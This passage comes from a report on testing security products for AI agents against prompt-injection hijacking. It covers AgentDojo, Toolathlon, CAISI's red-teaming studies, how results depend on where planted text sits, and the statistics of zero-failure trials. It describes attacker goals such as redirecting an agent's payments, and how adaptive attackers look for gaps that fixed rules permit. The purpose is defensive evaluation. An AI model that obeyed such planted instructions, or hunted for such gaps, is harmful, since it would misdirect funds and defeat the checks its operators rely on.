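| Coverage | Payments on the bank statement that have a gateway record, as a share of all payments | Counting only the agents the company knows about |
| Time to blocked access | Time from the signal to the first refused call | Stopping the clock when an administrator clicks "disable" |

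The company should record the time from the harmful action to the signal separately from the time it takes to withdraw the agent's access, because delays in detection and withdrawal need different fixes.

AMTSO separates outcomes that a single "success" rate would combine. If an alert arrives after the data has left, the product has detected the attack but not prevented it. If the model refuses the instruction without the product's help, the tester records a model refusal and doesn't credit the product. If the logs don't show what happened, the result is inconclusive. The draft also recommends testing authorised work that resembles an attack, such as a bulk export to an approved destination. For the invoice agent, a good test would be a month's bills from one supplier arriving together.

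### How AgentDojo and Toolathlon work

Published benchmarks can supply part of a trial. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. Each has invented data, a set of tools, and places where an attacker could insert text. The researchers wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. They then paired every task with every goal in the same setting:

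40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 tests

Code checks the agent's output and the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a judge model because planted text that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

In 17% of the tests, the tools needed for the task are also enough to carry out the attack. In the other 83%, a list of permitted tools could stop the attack without examining any arguments, which helps explain why the allow-list blocked most AgentDojo attacks in the Sapien tests. The invoice agent's main danger is like the 17%, because an attacker wants it to use the same payment tool it needs to pay bills. A high score on AgentDojo could therefore overstate how well a product would protect the invoice agent.

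The original AgentDojo also resets the agent between tasks, so it can't test planted text that takes effect during a later request. The benchmark has no access tokens to revoke and no permissions that change during a task.

Toolathlon, introduced in *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), is closer to office work in other respects. Its tasks use working applications instead of simulated ones. In one task, the agent finds students' homework in a mailbox, runs each attached program, and enters grades in the course software. Two thirds of the tasks start from existing data, such as a course with dozens of students. The requests are often vague, as real ones are. A script written for each task checks the final state.

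Toolathlon has no attackers and measures only whether the agent completes its task. An agent could read confidential files along the way and still pass. Zhou and Zhang point out that completing a task doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority.

Toolathlon's first results also show why testers need repeated runs. The best model in 2025 completed 38.6% of tasks on average. It completed 51.9% in at least one of three runs, but only 20.4% in all three. With so much variation, the small gap in completed runs between agents with and without Sapien could easily be due to chance.

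Zhou and Zhang want benchmarks to state what each task authorises, then change the conditions during the run. A company can do this in its own test copy. For example, the tester could have the simulated bank accept a payment without confirming it, and see whether the agent pays again. The tester could also withdraw the clerk's approval while a payment is waiting, or have two agents try to spend the same daily allowance at once.

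### Attacks that failed and harm the policy permits

Suppose the company plants instructions in 100 emails, and the agent ignores all of them. No harmful call reaches the gateway, so the test provides no evidence about whether the gateway's rules work. This is now common because some newer models resist most known attacks on their own.

| | The gateway would block the harmful call | The gateway would allow it |
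|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts it | The check stops the harm | The harm occurs |
| The agent doesn't attempt it | Two layers of protection | A gap that looks like a pass |

An ordinary attack test can't distinguish the two outcomes in the bottom row. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations should therefore examine both the agent's observed behaviour and the unauthorised effects that remain possible. In simplified form, if A is the set of effects the approved policy allows and E is the set that the credentials and checks would actually let through, a sound system satisfies

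E ⊆ A

A test with a live agent covers only the members of E that the agent happens to attempt. To test the rest, the company can replace the agent with a script that sends harmful calls straight to the gateway in the copied system. The script might try a payment one cent above the limit, a payment to the right supplier but the wrong account, an invoice the company has already paid, and a change to a supplier's bank details. The Sapien security tests also assumed a hijacked agent.

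Scripted calls also avoid a problem with AMTSO's rule that an attack is normally a valid test only if it can do harm without the product. If the model itself resists nearly every known attack, few valid tests would remain.

The company needs results from both tests. The live test measures how the model and the checks perform together, so the company has to repeat it after changing the model. The scripted test measures what a hijacked agent could do, but not how likely a hijacking is. Its results remain valid after a model change if the rules are fixed, but the company has to repeat this test too if a model writes the policies.

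### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

Developers can improve their defences against a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any one particular attack. They designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows how far testing with old attacks can understate the risk of hijacking. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. Its staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks specifically for an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The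 new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings. Current models are more resistant, so neither rate describes them.

Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they repeat an attack. CAISI tried attacks with five different goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so some goals must have been much harder to achieve than others. CAISI recommends examining each goal separately. An average can hide the difference between sending a stranger a harmless email and stealing a user's files.

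In a later public contest, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one success against every model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A company that collects test attacks should therefore prefer ones that have worked on a more resistant model.

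Attack success also depends on where the text is planted. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put identical text either in a tool's results or in its description and tested 13 models on AgentDojo. Changing the location reversed which model was more vulnerable in 35 of the 78 pairs (44.9%). Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through results and 74.6% through descriptions, while for GPT-4.1 the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. For most models, testing only attacks through results understated the higher of the two rates slightly, by a median of 1.4 percentage points, but a company can't tell in advance whether its model is an exception. Some defences that worked well against text in results also left models much more exposed to text in descriptions.

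Planted text can manipulate the models these studies attacked, but not a rule in code that allows payments only to registered accounts. An attacker who adapts to such a rule will look for something it permits, such as an inflated invoice from a registered supplier, or for a way to get an account registered. Testers trying to defeat the invoice agent's checks should therefore know the rules and have time to look for such gaps.

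### No failures in 400 trials

Suppose the company runs 400 independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75%

For large samples, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. At a rate of 0.75%, an attacker who sent 100 such emails would have about a 53% chance of at least one success.

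| Independent trials with no failure | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

CXI's clean result in Santos-Grueiro's 400 repository episodes is a real example. CXI couldn't parse the model's output in 73 of those episodes. If those 73 tested nothing, 327 remain, and the limit rises to 0.9%.

Trials are often less independent than they look. If the company runs each of 20 attack emails 20 times, it has 400 runs. But if each email gives the same result every time, the company has learned no more than it would from 20 trials, and the limit is 13.9%. Writing more varied attacks would then be more useful than repeating the old ones.

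Even with independent trials, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. An attacker who studies the system isn't choosing at random from the company's collection, so no number of successful defences against it can establish a limit on their success rate.

### Evidence on commercial products

No independent laboratory appears to have published detection and false-alarm rates for a commercial agent security product by early December 2026. Test methods are only now emerging. NSS Labs (2026) announced a method for testing AI protection systems in April, and AMTSO (2026) accepted comments on its own draft until 20 July. Several security vendors contributed to the AMTSO draft. MITRE (2025), which runs independent tests of enterprise security products, focused its latest published round on cloud attacks and espionage.

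Neither Zenity's announcement nor Microsoft's Defender examples include detection rates. VectorCertain reports a 100% protection rate over 14,208 tests. If those were independent trials, the results would be compatible with a failure rate of at most 0.02%. But the company ran the tests internally, so the result depends on which attacks it chose. The headline of its press release, *MITRE Cybersecurity Evaluation Reveals Industry-Wide Protection Gaps, VectorCertain Claims 100% Block Rate*, mentions MITRE, but the company acknowledges in the text that MITRE did not publish these results.

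Outside assessments of the agents themselves are easier to find. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports on ratings of 100 agents, based on their exposure to attack, the damage they could do and their controls. These ratings may help a company choose an agent, but they don't measure how many attacks a separate security product would stop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that nine of 30 agents had no documented guardrails. Only four had a published safety report on the agent itself, and enterprise platforms tended to rely on compliance and data security instead of testing the agent.

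*AgentCanary* (2026) tested three open-source defences on five models. The defences sometimes made the agents less useful, and in some cases made the overall score worse than having no defence. A company therefore can't assume that a defence that helped one model will help the one it uses.

The most informative results from live use come from Uber's ADR system and Anthropic's judge model, both described earlier. Each company reported on its own system, but both published unflattering figures, which makes their reports more credible than ones claiming a perfect score. Both studied mainly coding agents, so their results cannot predict how well a product would protect an agent that pays suppliers.

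### Questions for a supplier

- How many of the test attacks did harm when the product was off?
- Did the product stop the others, or did the model ignore them?
- Which harmful calls would the product still allow from a hijacked agent?
- Did the attackers know how the defence worked, and could they try again after a failure?
- Did anyone change the rules after seeing the test cases?
- How many harmless sessions raised an alarm, and how many legitimate tasks failed?
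- Who chose the tests, and which model, tools and product settings did they use?

Rule changes can matter even when a supplier reports its results openly. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a system for intercepting tool calls, reports 96.7% accuracy on 630 independently written scenarios, using rules that its developers had patched. On another 300 scenarios, accuracy was 95.0% with the production rules and 97.0% with four extra rules added for compatibility with the benchmark. A buyer would want the accuracy of the rules it will run, measured on cases the developers had not seen when they wrote those rules.
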